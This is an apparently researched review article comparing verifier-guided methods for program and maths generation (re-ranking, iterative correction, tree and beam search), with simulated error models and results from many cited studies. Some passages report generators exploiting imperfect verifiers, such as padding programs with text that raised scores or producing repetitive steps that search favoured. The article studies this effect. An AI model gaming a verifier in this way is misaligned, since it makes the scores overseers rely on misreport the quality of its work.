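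Execution improved every score in the table, but it did not give correction or tree search a significant lead over re-ranking anywhere. The clearest case is GPT-3.5-Turbo on Spider, because its discrimination accuracy of 90.0 per cent is right at the supposed threshold. Out of 400 questions, re-ranking solved 268, correction 270 and tree search 264. With an oracle, correction and tree search each solved about twenty more questions than re-ranking.

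Results with the fine-tuned verifier on Spider show that correction and tree search need a more accurate verifier than re-ranking does. Re-ranking five candidates with this verifier solved 70.3 per cent of problems, close to the 71.0 per cent it reached with an oracle. Correction and tree search with the same verifier fell eight to nine points short of their own oracle scores and ended up below re-ranking.

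Bird doesn't fit a simple 90 per cent rule so well. With execution, correction beat re-ranking with all three verifiers, by eight to ten questions out of 300, although their discrimination accuracies ranged from only 79.6 to 89.2 per cent. None of these gains was statistically significant, and the three runs are not independent because they used the same questions and generator. Correction may plausibly do better on Bird because re-ranking finds a right query for fewer than a quarter of the questions, which leaves few right answers to spoil and many wrong ones to improve. On Spider, most re-ranked answers are already right.

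On GSM8K, where tree search again covered only 100 problems, none of the differences between the methods was significant.

### How long did each method take?

On Bird, with execution added, the average times per question were:

| Verifier | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 17.1 s | 67.9 s | 272.9 s |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17.9 s | 49.5 s | 262.8 s |
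| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 16.4 s | 84.5 s | 266.3 s |

With the fine-tuned verifier, re-ranking would take about an hour and twenty minutes for 300 questions. Tree search would take 22 hours, and it solved six fewer of them. If time grows in proportion to the number of candidate queries, re-ranking could examine about 80 per question in the time tree search needs.

Running the programs made tree search faster overall. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average time fell from 405.2 seconds to 262.8 because the check quickly ruled out branches that led to broken queries. Correction became slower with GPT-3.5-Turbo and with the fine-tuned model because, as in the simulation, it wrongly stopped less often.

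### Why did correction and tree search lose right answers?

Chen and colleagues examined the problems that re-ranking solved but correction or tree search did not. Their verifiers were a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B for SQL and GPT-3.5-Turbo for maths, both aided by program execution. They called a failure a discrimination error if the verifier scored a wrong program above a correct one, and an exploration error if the method stopped before finding a correct program.

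Their analysis covers only losses. The last column uses the total scores to add gains, the number of problems each method solved that re-ranking did not.

| Benchmark and method | Discrimination errors | Exploration errors | Gains over re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, correction | 29 | 8 | 28 |
| Spider, tree search | 17 | 11 | 17 |
| Bird, correction | 9 | 8 | 25 |
| Bird, tree search | 12 | 12 | 18 |
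| GSM8K, correction | 30 | 18 | 52 |
| GSM8K, tree search (100 problems) | 6 | 3 | – |

The methods had similar total scores but often solved different problems. On GSM8K, correction and re-ranking had different outcomes on 100 of the 500 problems, yet correction solved only four more overall. Some of these differences may be luck, if the two runs drew different candidates. But the elaborate methods did find right answers that re-ranking missed, and they missed about as many that re-ranking found.

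In 15 of the 29 discrimination errors on Spider, iterative correction had already found the right query, but a later, wrong revision scored higher and replaced it. If it had kept those 15 queries, correction would have solved 287 questions instead of 272, more than the 281 that re-ranking solved.

A score limit can also fail in the opposite direction. When Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its own queries, it gave 99 per cent of the results a confidence score of at least 90 per cent, although fewer than half were right. A loop that stopped at a score of 90 per cent would almost always stop after one round.

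Searching for longer or sampling more varied programs could reduce the exploration errors, but Chen and colleagues point out that this would make slow methods even slower. It might not raise accuracy either, since every new wrong program is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake.

### Why did correction collapse in maths?

The worst result in the study came from iterative self-correction on GSM8K, with CodeLlama-13B as both generator and verifier. It solved 10.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 39.7 per cent for re-ranking with the same model and 39.4 per cent for greedy generation.

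When asked to fix a program, CodeLlama-13B often copied it and added explanations and correction steps in ordinary English, which stopped the program from running. The added text also repeated words from the maths problem, and this overlap raised the verifier's score. The broken version therefore outscored the original and replaced it, even if the original was correct.

This systematic error did little damage in re-ranking, because the generator rarely mixed English into its first attempts. But it did mix in English when asked for a correction, and the verifier overrated the result. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the verifier, correction fell only to 37.0 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes scored the first program above 0.99, which ended the loop before the generator could add anything.

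The execution check fixed the problem by giving every broken program a score of 0, so that it could no longer replace a working one. Correction then solved 42.2 per cent with CodeLlama-13B and 48.4 per cent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both results were within a point of re-ranking, so correction wasn't worth the extra time here.

### How far do these results reach?

Chen and colleagues used one generator and acknowledge that a different one could change how the methods compare. They tested only programs, because turning a plan in ordinary language into actions takes a further step that can introduce errors. They left out the generator's own probabilities, which some systems combine with the verifier's score, after early trials gave mixed results.

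Faulty reference answers are another source of uncertainty. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* found errors in 52.8 per cent of the questions it examined from Bird. In one, the user asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. A verifier that correctly rejected this query would be marked wrong. *GBV-SQL* (2025) identified 245 such faults in the 1,034 questions of Spider's development set. Unlike the simulated verifier, a real model judges the query for itself, so faulty references can lower its measured accuracy.

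All the models date from 2023, and the verifiers had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. Newer models can still do poorly under that restriction. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* that Qwen3-Coder-30B scored the right program above the wrong one in only about 63 per cent of pairs for the same problem. When they let another model, gpt-oss-20b, reason before its verdict, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right programs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) rose from 62.4 to 67.8 per cent.

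## Why do verifier errors cost tree search more than re-ranking?

Iyengar writes the chance that a system returns a right answer as a product:

success = (chance that a right candidate exists) × (chance that it is chosen, if it exists).

The first factor is coverage, which tree search mainly aims to raise. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that independent sampling finishes a whole solution even after an early mistake, and may generate the same correct steps many times. Tree search avoids this waste, which the paper treats as a gain in efficiency because in theory enough independent samples would find the same answers. But tree search also uses more verdicts from the verifier and acts on them sooner, which puts the second factor at risk.

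### Re-ranking makes one choice

Iyengar's formula for picking at random among the accepted answers also applies to the simulated verifier, which accepts right answers at a rate of τ and wrong ones at 1 − τ. If p is the chance that one answer is right and s = τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p) is the share of answers accepted, the chance of success with N answers is

(τp/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) + (1 − τ)p(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹.

The second term covers the cases in which the verifier rejects every answer and the system returns one at random. It adds less than one percentage point when p = 0.3, N = 5 and τ is at least 0.8.

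The limit for large N, τp/s, falls quickly as problems get harder. At τ = 0.9 it is 0.79 for p = 0.3, 0.50 for p = 0.1 and 0.08 for p = 0.01, where accepted wrong answers far outnumber accepted right ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a limit in real programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary HumanEval tests, then checked them against a much larger hidden set of tests. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Extra attempts weren't harmful in themselves, but when wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

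### A dead end gets several chances at a high score

Call a partial answer *dead* if it contains a mistake that no continuation can repair, and *live* otherwise. Every completion of a dead branch is wrong, so the branch should score 0. But Chen and colleagues' tree search keeps only the best score, so the branch scores 1 if the verifier misjudges even one of M completions. The chance of this is 1 − τᴹ, the same formula as for a false stop in iterative correction:

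| τ | One completion | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 5% |

The verifier would have to be about 98 per cent accurate to keep false top scores below 10 per cent with five completions.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in decision analysis. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is correct on average, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85.

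A live branch benefits less from extra completions, since it often deserves its top score anyway. Suppose 45 per cent of its completions are right. At τ = 0.9, the chance that at least one of five gets a top score is L = 0.95. For a dead branch the chance is D = 0.41. If only one of the two gets a top score, the search follows that one. If both do or neither does, it picks at random. It therefore chooses the live branch with probability

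½ + (L − D)/2,

which here is 0.77. At τ = 0.8 it is only 0.64.

More completions can make this choice worse. At τ = 0.9, the chance of choosing the live branch changes with M as follows:

| Completions per branch | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live branch chosen | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The first few completions help because they give the live branch a chance to produce a right answer. Further completions mostly raise the chance that a dead branch gets a top score. With twenty completions, this happens 88 per cent of the time, and the choice between the branches is close to random. By contrast, a larger N always makes re-ranking more accurate in this model, as long as τ is above one half.

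The effect doesn't depend on completions. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses searches in which a process reward model scores partial answers directly, and treats each score as the true value plus a bias and normally distributed noise. When the search keeps only the top scorer, a single branch that can't lead to a correct answer is enough to mislead it if an error raises that branch's score above the others.

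The risk that a dead branch scores highest grows quickly with the number of branches. Suppose the verifier has no bias and one live branch is better than each dead one by two standard deviations of the noise. The live branch outscores any particular dead one 92 per cent of the time, so the verifier's discrimination accuracy is above 90 per cent. But it comes first only 76 per cent of the time against five dead branches, and 55 per cent against twenty. Re-ranking also compares many scores, but only once, whereas tree search does so at every step.

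*Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) analyzes a version of this bias in reinforcement learning. It derives how much taking the maximum over noisy values inflates a branch's score, and shows that the inflation grows with the number of end points below the branch. With four actions per step and a depth of three, the action that the agent's policy prefers has 16 end points below it, while the three alternatives have 48 in total. The best score among the alternatives is therefore inflated more, which can lead the agent to choose one of them wrongly.

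### The errors multiply from step to step

Suppose a problem has three steps, each with one right option and one wrong one. The generator picks the right option with probability 0.67 at each step, so a complete answer is right with probability 0.67³, or about 0.30. Tree search scores both options at every step. At the first two steps, an option's score is the highest the verifier gives to any of five completions. At the third step the answer is complete, so the verifier scores each option once. The search never revisits an earlier choice.

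The live branch in the previous calculation was the first step of this problem, since two steps remain and 0.67² is about 0.45. After the second step, a completion of a live branch is right with probability 0.67. Tree search solves the problem only if it makes all three choices correctly, so their probabilities multiply:

| τ | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Tree search | Re-ranking, 5 answers |
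|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

With a perfect verifier, tree search clearly beats re-ranking because it nearly always finds a right answer, while re-ranking has none among its five candidates in one case in six. As τ falls, tree search loses accuracy much faster, and re-ranking overtakes it at about τ = 0.96. At τ = 0.8, tree search's first choice is slightly worse than the generator's own, which is right 67 per cent of the time, so the search would do better to accept the generator's first suggestion without using the verifier.

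This example illustrates the mechanism and is not fitted to data. Its crossing point depends heavily on how hard the problem is. If a complete answer is right with probability 0.16 instead of 0.30, again spread evenly over three steps, the methods cross at a verifier accuracy of about 0.86. If it is right with probability 0.6, they cross only above 0.99, because five samples nearly always include a right answer and search can add little. Chen and colleagues' curves crossed between 0.8 and 0.9, but each of their benchmarks mixed easy and hard problems, so a single crossing point averages over problems where search helps and problems where it hurts.

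Each additional step adds another factor to the product. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a related method of generating answers step by step, even small verifier errors can add up to complete failure as answers get longer.

### What if both methods get the same number of verdicts?

The comparison above favours tree search, which uses 22 verdicts: ten at each of the first two steps and two at the last. Re-ranking uses five. If re-ranking also gets 22, it wins at every τ:

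| τ | Tree search, 22 verdicts | Re-ranking, 22 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 0.97 | >0.99 |

Comparing the methods by number of verdicts is slightly unfair to tree search, since many of its completions start from a partial answer and take less compute to generate. Tree search generates 36 single steps, enough for twelve complete answers. Re-ranking twelve answers still beats it at every τ in the table, though with a perfect verifier only by 0.99 to 0.97.

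Tree search loses here because it discards right answers it has already found. When it makes its first choice, its ten completions include a right answer 95 per cent of the time. With a perfect verifier, the system could return that answer at once. Instead, the search uses the completions only to score the two openings, and then has to find a right answer again.

Equal budgets don't always favour independent sampling, however. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, compares it with a search that repeatedly modifies its current candidate and keeps the new version if it scores higher. This is closer to iterative correction than to tree search, but it raises the same question of whether to build on earlier verdicts or start afresh. In Li's simulation, quality is a number without an upper limit, measured in standard deviations. In one version of the search, the verifier scores both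 candidates again at every comparison. In the other, the current candidate keeps its old score. The table gives the true quality of the result:

| Verifier noise | Evaluations | Independent sampling | Search, scored again | Search, old score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the spread in quality | 512 | 2.16 | 1.17 | 2.03 |
| As large as the spread in quality | 8,192 | 2.69 | 1.14 | 3.52 |
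| One third of the spread | 512 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 6.01 |
| One third of the spread | 32,768 | 3.92 | 3.64 | 10.41 |

With a noisy verifier, independent sampling beat the search with fresh scores at every budget. With a more accurate one, that search led at intermediate budgets and then fell behind again. This search stopped improving once mistaken replacements cancelled out the good ones. The search that kept old scores eventually won at both noise levels, even though those scores were too high. Candidates in Li's simulation can always be improved, unlike answers in the three-step problem, which are either right or wrong. A search that starts from a good candidate can therefore reach quality that independent samples almost never have.

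Li also ran searches in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote rules for planning a travelling salesman's route. Each method had 300 evaluations. When scores were noisy, based on 1, 4 or 16 test maps, re-ranking a set of freshly written programs beat the search. With 64 maps, the search won by 1.068 to 1.043, where 1 is the quality of the starting program. This is consistent with search needing a more accurate verifier than re-ranking, but Li ran each setting only six times and the results varied widely. In a second task, packing items into bins, the winner at every noise level depended on the prompt. The search won when the prompt asked for an improved or alternative version of the current program, and lost when it asked for a complete rewrite.

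### When does search still pay?

Search has the greatest advantage on long problems that the generator almost never solves in one attempt. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, analyse an extreme case. An answer has D steps with two equally likely options each, and only one sequence is right. Generating whole answers until one is right takes 2ᴰ·D calls to the generator on average. If a perfect verifier checks each step as soon as the generator proposes it, 2D calls are enough. For ten steps that is 10,240 calls against 20, and for twenty steps about 21 million against 40.

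Search can keep its advantage even with a fairly inaccurate verifier. Suppose the problem has ten such steps and the verifier scores both options directly at each step, with accuracy τ. The search succeeds with probability τ¹⁰, which is 0.90 at τ = 0.99, 0.35 at τ = 0.9 and 0.11 at τ = 0.8. Re-ranking with the same verifier does far worse, however many answers it samples. Only one answer in 1,024 is right, so re-ranking's limit, τp/s, is 0.09, 0.009 and 0.004 at the same values of τ. Search improves the second factor of the product here as well as the first, because it never has to pick one right answer from among a thousand wrong ones.

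These gains require a verifier that can judge a partial answer. Scoring a partial answer by its completions doesn't work on this problem, because only one completion in 512 is right after a right first step. Even with a perfect verifier, both possible first steps nearly always score 0, so the search has to choose between them at random. With five completions per option and no backtracking, tree search finds the right answer in 1.7 per cent of cases after 92 verdicts, compared with 8.6 per cent for re-ranking 92 answers. Such ties also hurt tree search on Bird.

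On the earlier three-step problem, direct scoring needs only six verdicts. It performs as well as re-ranking six answers when τ is about 0.90. This matches the published threshold only by coincidence, since the crossing point changes with the difficulty of the problem.

Wei and colleagues advise against search when problems are short or easy, because it adds computation for little benefit, and when scores are only weakly related to correctness. They report typical gains of 10 to 40 per cent over greedy generation in maths and programming, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement re-ranking could have achieved.

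### Which assumptions matter most?

Scoring each branch by its best score causes most of tree search's losses in the three-step example. If each branch got the average of its five scores instead, the first choice at τ = 0.9 would be right 90 per cent of the time rather than 77 per cent. The whole search's probability of success would rise from 0.55 to 0.79, the same as re-ranking 22 answers. LATS uses this kind of averaging. It prevents a single false verdict from giving a dead branch a top score, but it helps only if the verifier's errors are largely independent.

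The calculations so far assume that the verifier's errors are independent of one another. If the verifier instead misjudged either every answer to a problem or none, tree search at τ = 0.9 would solve the three-step problem with probability 0.88, compared with 0.75 for re-ranking five answers and 0.90 for re-ranking 22. Real errors lie between these extremes, and errors that several judges share can also favour particular wrong answers.

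The example also rules out backtracking. Chen and colleagues' search can return to an earlier branch, but only if the scores in its current one fall. After a wrong first step at τ = 0.9, neither option at the second step can lead to a correct answer, yet at least one of them gets a top score 65 per cent of the time. Usually, then, nothing triggers backtracking, which helps explain why the search rarely left a bad branch. Keeping several branches at once gives more protection but doesn't remove the risk. Joo and Klabjan point out that a search with w branches goes wrong only if w verifier errors coincide.

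Finally, the example gives the verifier the same accuracy at every step. That is reasonable when it scores completions, which are whole answers, but optimistic when it scores partial answers directly. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the correlation between a process reward model's scores and whether the final answer was right. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search therefore uses the least reliable scores to make its early choices, which affect everything that follows. If accuracy on the three-step problem were 0.80 at the first step, 0.85 at the second and 0.90 at the third, direct scoring would succeed with probability 0.61, compared with 0.73 if accuracy were 0.90 throughout.

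## Has tree search beaten re-ranking in later tests with learned verifiers?

Chen and colleagues' verifiers judged finished programs, so tree search had to complete a branch before scoring it. Other researchers have trained verifiers to score unfinished solutions directly, which takes less compute and could in principle let tree search beat re-ranking with a less accurate verifier. Tree search has beaten re-ranking at small compute budgets, on harder questions and on one kind of puzzle. In most other comparisons it has tied or lost, often while using more compute.

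### How does a verifier learn to score single steps?

Two common kinds of learned verifier are the process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct, and the *outcome value model*, which predicts how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. In the earlier problem about boots that cost five dollars more than two pairs of heels, suppose a solution begins by subtracting 33 from 66. A process reward model may score this step highly because the calculation is correct. An outcome value model should give it a low score because solutions that begin this way rarely reach the correct answer of 104 dollars.

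Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained both an outcome value model and a process reward model. For the outcome value model, they generated 50 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 100 to each MATH problem. They labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct, then trained the model to predict that label from partial solutions. A process reward model needs a label for each step. People can write these labels, but it is cheaper to complete the solution several times from each step and count how often the final answer is correct. A process reward model trained on such labels is very similar to a value model.

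Both kinds can guide *beam search*, a tree search that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. With a beam of eight and 64 candidates, one of Yu and colleagues' settings, it works like this:

1. Generate 64 possible first steps.
2. Score them with the verifier and keep the best eight.
3. Generate eight continuations of each, which makes 64 candidates again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all eight solutions are complete.

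The system then has to choose one of the eight as its answer. Joo and Klabjan point out that re-ranking is a special case of beam search in which each partial solution gets only one continuation. At the other extreme, a beam of one keeps only the best-scored step each time. The methods therefore differ mainly in how early the verifier discards candidates.

### An early lead that faded

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with re-ranking on 500 MATH questions. Both methods used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and could generate the equivalent of up to 256 answers per question.

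The first verifier was trained on a public dataset of solution steps labelled by humans. Even re-ranking selected solutions that this verifier had wrongly scored highly, probably because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and PaLM 2's looked different. Its replacement was a process reward model trained on completions of PaLM 2's own steps. Tree search and re-ranking both added up the scores of candidates that gave the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total, which combines re-ranking with voting.

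With small budgets, beam search did significantly better than re-ranking. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind at large budgets. A third method, lookahead search, generally did worst, even though it extended each candidate by up to three more steps before scoring it, which should make the scores more accurate. Part of the reason is that the extra steps use up the budget. With three extra steps per candidate, a budget of 256 answers allows only 64 beams.

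Which method did better depended as much on the difficulty of the question as on the budget. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while re-ranking did not. On levels three and four, beam search consistently beat re-ranking. Neither method made much progress on level five. In the three-step example in the previous section, too, search can win with a less accurate verifier when the problem is harder.

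Search had exploited the verifier, producing some solutions that ended in repetitive steps that added nothing and others that stopped after one or two steps. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy questions the verifier is mostly right, so further search mainly amplifies its quirks.

Picking the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched re-ranking while generating a quarter as many answers, for example 16 instead of 64. The comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty.

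### Why does beam search lose right answers?

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. They measured coverage when both methods produced the same number of complete solutions. With one solution each, beam search led by up to about 20 points. With a process reward model on GSM8K, beam search was behind at 16 solutions. With an outcome value model on MATH, repeated sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

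The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between search and repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath. For the last column, the researchers trained the generator and verifier only on levels 1 to 4 of MATH's five difficulty levels, so level 5 was unfamiliar.

| Verifier and sample size | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
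| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, search did worst on the harder problems, where Snell and colleagues had found it most useful. The results probably conflict mainly because the two studies used different measures. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which counts right answers from repeated sampling even if a real verifier might never pick them out, while Snell and colleagues made the verifier choose one answer. Yu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that re-ranking would have beaten search. Coverage equals final accuracy only if an exact checker makes the last choice, as in theorem proving.

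Search's early lead isn't a lead over re-ranking either, because at a sample size of one, repeated sampling produces a single answer and the verifier has nothing to re-rank. Search already uses the verifier at that point, to choose among eight candidates at every step. It loses at larger sample sizes even though it always generates eight times as many steps as repeated sampling.

These losses arise because beam search can discard every branch that could still lead to a right answer. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Thirty-two attempts then have a 97 per cent chance of including a right answer. If the verifier has a 20 per cent chance of discarding all the promising branches at some step, beam search can succeed at most 80 per cent of the time, however many solutions it completes.

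Yu and colleagues tested whether a partial solution was "live", meaning it could still lead to a correct answer, by completing it 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches guided by the outcome value model, live partial solutions were available at some step and the verifier kept none of them. In the rest, the generator produced no live ones. As the number of candidate first steps rose towards 256, more problems had a live one among them, but the verifier's success in keeping one barely improved and sometimes fell.

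Yu and colleagues tried two ways to rely less on the verifier. The first picks candidates at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to survive. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the scores count less. At 10, the highest temperature they tried, the best candidate is only about 11 per cent more likely to be drawn than the worst if scores run from 0 to 1. Yet random selection at this temperature kept a live branch more often than choosing the top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on unfamiliar problems.

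That is less damning than it sounds, because eight candidates chosen at random from 64 will usually include a live branch if many of them are live. If a quarter are live, the chance is about 90 per cent. The verifier's top eight are probably similar to one another, so one misjudgement can affect all of them.

The second remedy completes each partial solution once and scores the result with the same verifier. Using this score alone improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which suggests that the verifier judges finished solutions better than unfinished ones. Snell and colleagues' lookahead search used a similar idea and performed worse, but they counted the extra generation in its compute. Yu and colleagues measured only how often a live branch survived, not how many more problems each remedy solved.

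They did not test larger verifiers or more training data, either of which might reduce the failures. They also describe the step labels used to train their process reward model as noisy and incomplete, which may be why it did worse than the outcome value model.

### Search and re-ranking with the same verifier

Cinquin and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison, on 23 sets of maths problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the process reward model came from the same family. Their tests included *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which repeatedly picks a promising branch, completes it and averages the resulting scores. LATS works in this way. The table gives the mean percentage of problems solved:

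| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coverage with eight answers | 79.8 |
| Re-ranking eight answers by the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, four beams | 71.9 |
| Best-scored step each time, six options | 71.6 |
| Majority vote among eight answers | 71.4 |
| MCTS | 71.2 |
| Re-ranking eight answers by the sum of the step scores | 67.6 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than re-ranking, but they generated considerably more text. Committing to the best-scored step each time was significantly worse, and raising the number of options from six to 20 did not improve it. Within re-ranking, switching between the last step's score and the sum of all the scores changed the result by five points, more than the gap between re-ranking and most kinds of search.

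Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scored partial solution in its list, as Chen and colleagues' tree search does. Unlike theirs, it scores partial solutions directly, and it did far worse than the other methods. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weakness of search to the unreliable early scores described in the previous section. MCTS, which uses only the scores of finished solutions, ranked best on average among the tree searches. The verifier was also less reliable outside its two training benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. This affects re-ranking too, which beat a simple majority vote by only 1.3 points.

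One verifier and one generator can't settle the matter. A second comparison, in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026), used a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its generator, Dream-v0-Instruct-7B, attempted all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with matched amounts of computation:

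| Budget | Guided search | Re-ranking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| 8 | 65.2 | 75.1 | 81.1 |
| 32 | 70.0 | 82.7 | 91.1 |

Re-ranking won at every budget above one, and its lead grew from 10 points at a budget of 8 to almost 13 at 32. Guided search scored 73.7 per cent at a budget of 24 but did worse at 32. Some of the gap may come from the verifiers, because guided search used a process reward model, while re-ranking used a reward model trained to judge finished answers.

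Search came out ahead in Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, presented at the planning conference ICAPS. They tested a search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Llama2-7B, fine-tuned for each task, proposed the steps, and a value network trained on its solutions scored them. The same network scored 32 complete answers for re-ranking. The table shows accuracy and approximate token use per problem, where a token is a word or part of a word:

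| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | Game of 24 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking, 32 answers | 53.4 | 3,500 | 54.1 | 2,500 |
| Search, small budget | 56.0 | 500–2,000 | 74.4 | 200–2,000 |
| Search, medium budget | 56.7 | 6,000–8,000 | 84.3 | 2,000–4,000 |
| Search, large budget | 53.6 | 16,000–18,000 | 82.9 | 4,000–6,000 |

Even the small search beat re-ranking while using fewer tokens. On GSM8K, search led by less than three points, and the lead disappeared at the large budget, even though search then used about five times as many tokens as re-ranking. On the Game of 24, search led by 20 to 30 points. Tree of Thoughts first succeeded on this puzzle, and its partial solutions are easy to judge. The network had also trained on puzzles of the same kind.

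The re-ranking baseline may have been weaker than it could have been. Ugadiarov and colleagues generated its answers at a temperature of 1.0, which produces more varied and error-prone answers than the 0.7 they used for the value network's training data. They also tested re-ranking with only one number of answers.

The ReSCALE paper attributes the decline at large budgets to the search returning repeatedly to a few steps and neglecting the rest. ReSCALE spreads its trials more evenly at first. With eight possible first steps and 24 trials, it tries each step once and drops the worst four, tries each of the remaining four twice and drops the worst two, then tries the last two four times each. With the same generator and value network, it reached 58.4 per cent on GSM8K and 85.3 per cent on the Game of 24 at the large budget. A better search procedure can therefore recover some of the losses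 without a better verifier.

### What were the large gains measured against?

Published gains from tree search are often much larger than these. Wei and colleagues, whose figure of 10 to 40 per cent compares search with greedy generation rather than re-ranking, warn that comparisons between papers mix up the size of the generator, the cost of verification and the hardware. To make costs comparable, they propose an approximate measure of computation per problem:

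C ≈ 2·P₁·T₁ + 2·P₂·T₂ + V,

where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the verifier, T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tokens they process, and V is the cost of other checks, such as running tests. If both models have 7 billion parameters, reading an answer once with the verifier costs about as much as writing it. Counting only the generator's tokens would then miss half of the total.

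*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest results for search. It raised the MATH score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 58.8 to 90.0 per cent, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview. The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, and its generator writes each step both in words and as Python code. It discards any step whose code fails to run, and a learned verifier scores the rest.

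Even when step scores are estimated from many completions, they are too imprecise to show which of several good steps is best, but they do separate good steps from bad ones. Guan and colleagues therefore trained this verifier to rank the two highest-scored candidates at each step above the two lowest-scored. This is close to training it directly for discrimination accuracy on single steps.

The 31-point gain combines the effects of retraining and search. The original model scored 58.8 per cent, while the 90.0 per cent came from a model that had been through four rounds of retraining on solutions found by search, drawn from 747,000 problems. Increasing the number of search paths at test time from eight to 64 raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 90.0 per cent. The result is strong evidence that search can produce good training data when known answers can confirm which solutions are right. It doesn't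 show how much search adds at test time compared with re-ranking answers from the same retrained model.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with extra computation at test time outperformed one with 405 billion. The smaller model used whichever of re-ranking, beam search and a more varied form of beam search worked best in each setting. The best method depended on the generator, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so the result supports choosing between search and re-ranking case by case.

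### When the generator judges its own steps

Search doesn't need a separate verifier. It can keep the partial solutions that the generator itself considers most probable. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compares this with a process reward model, using the same generators and the same beam search. The table shows the change in accuracy when the beam widened from one to four:

| Generator | Scored by the generator's own probabilities | Scored by a process reward model |
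|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |

Whether a wider search helped or hurt depended only on the verifier, which supports Chen and colleagues' main point. But the wider search was compared with a beam of one, so the result doesn't show whether re-ranking would have gained as much from the process reward model. On Cinquin and colleagues' problems, re-ranking beat both a beam of one and a beam of four.

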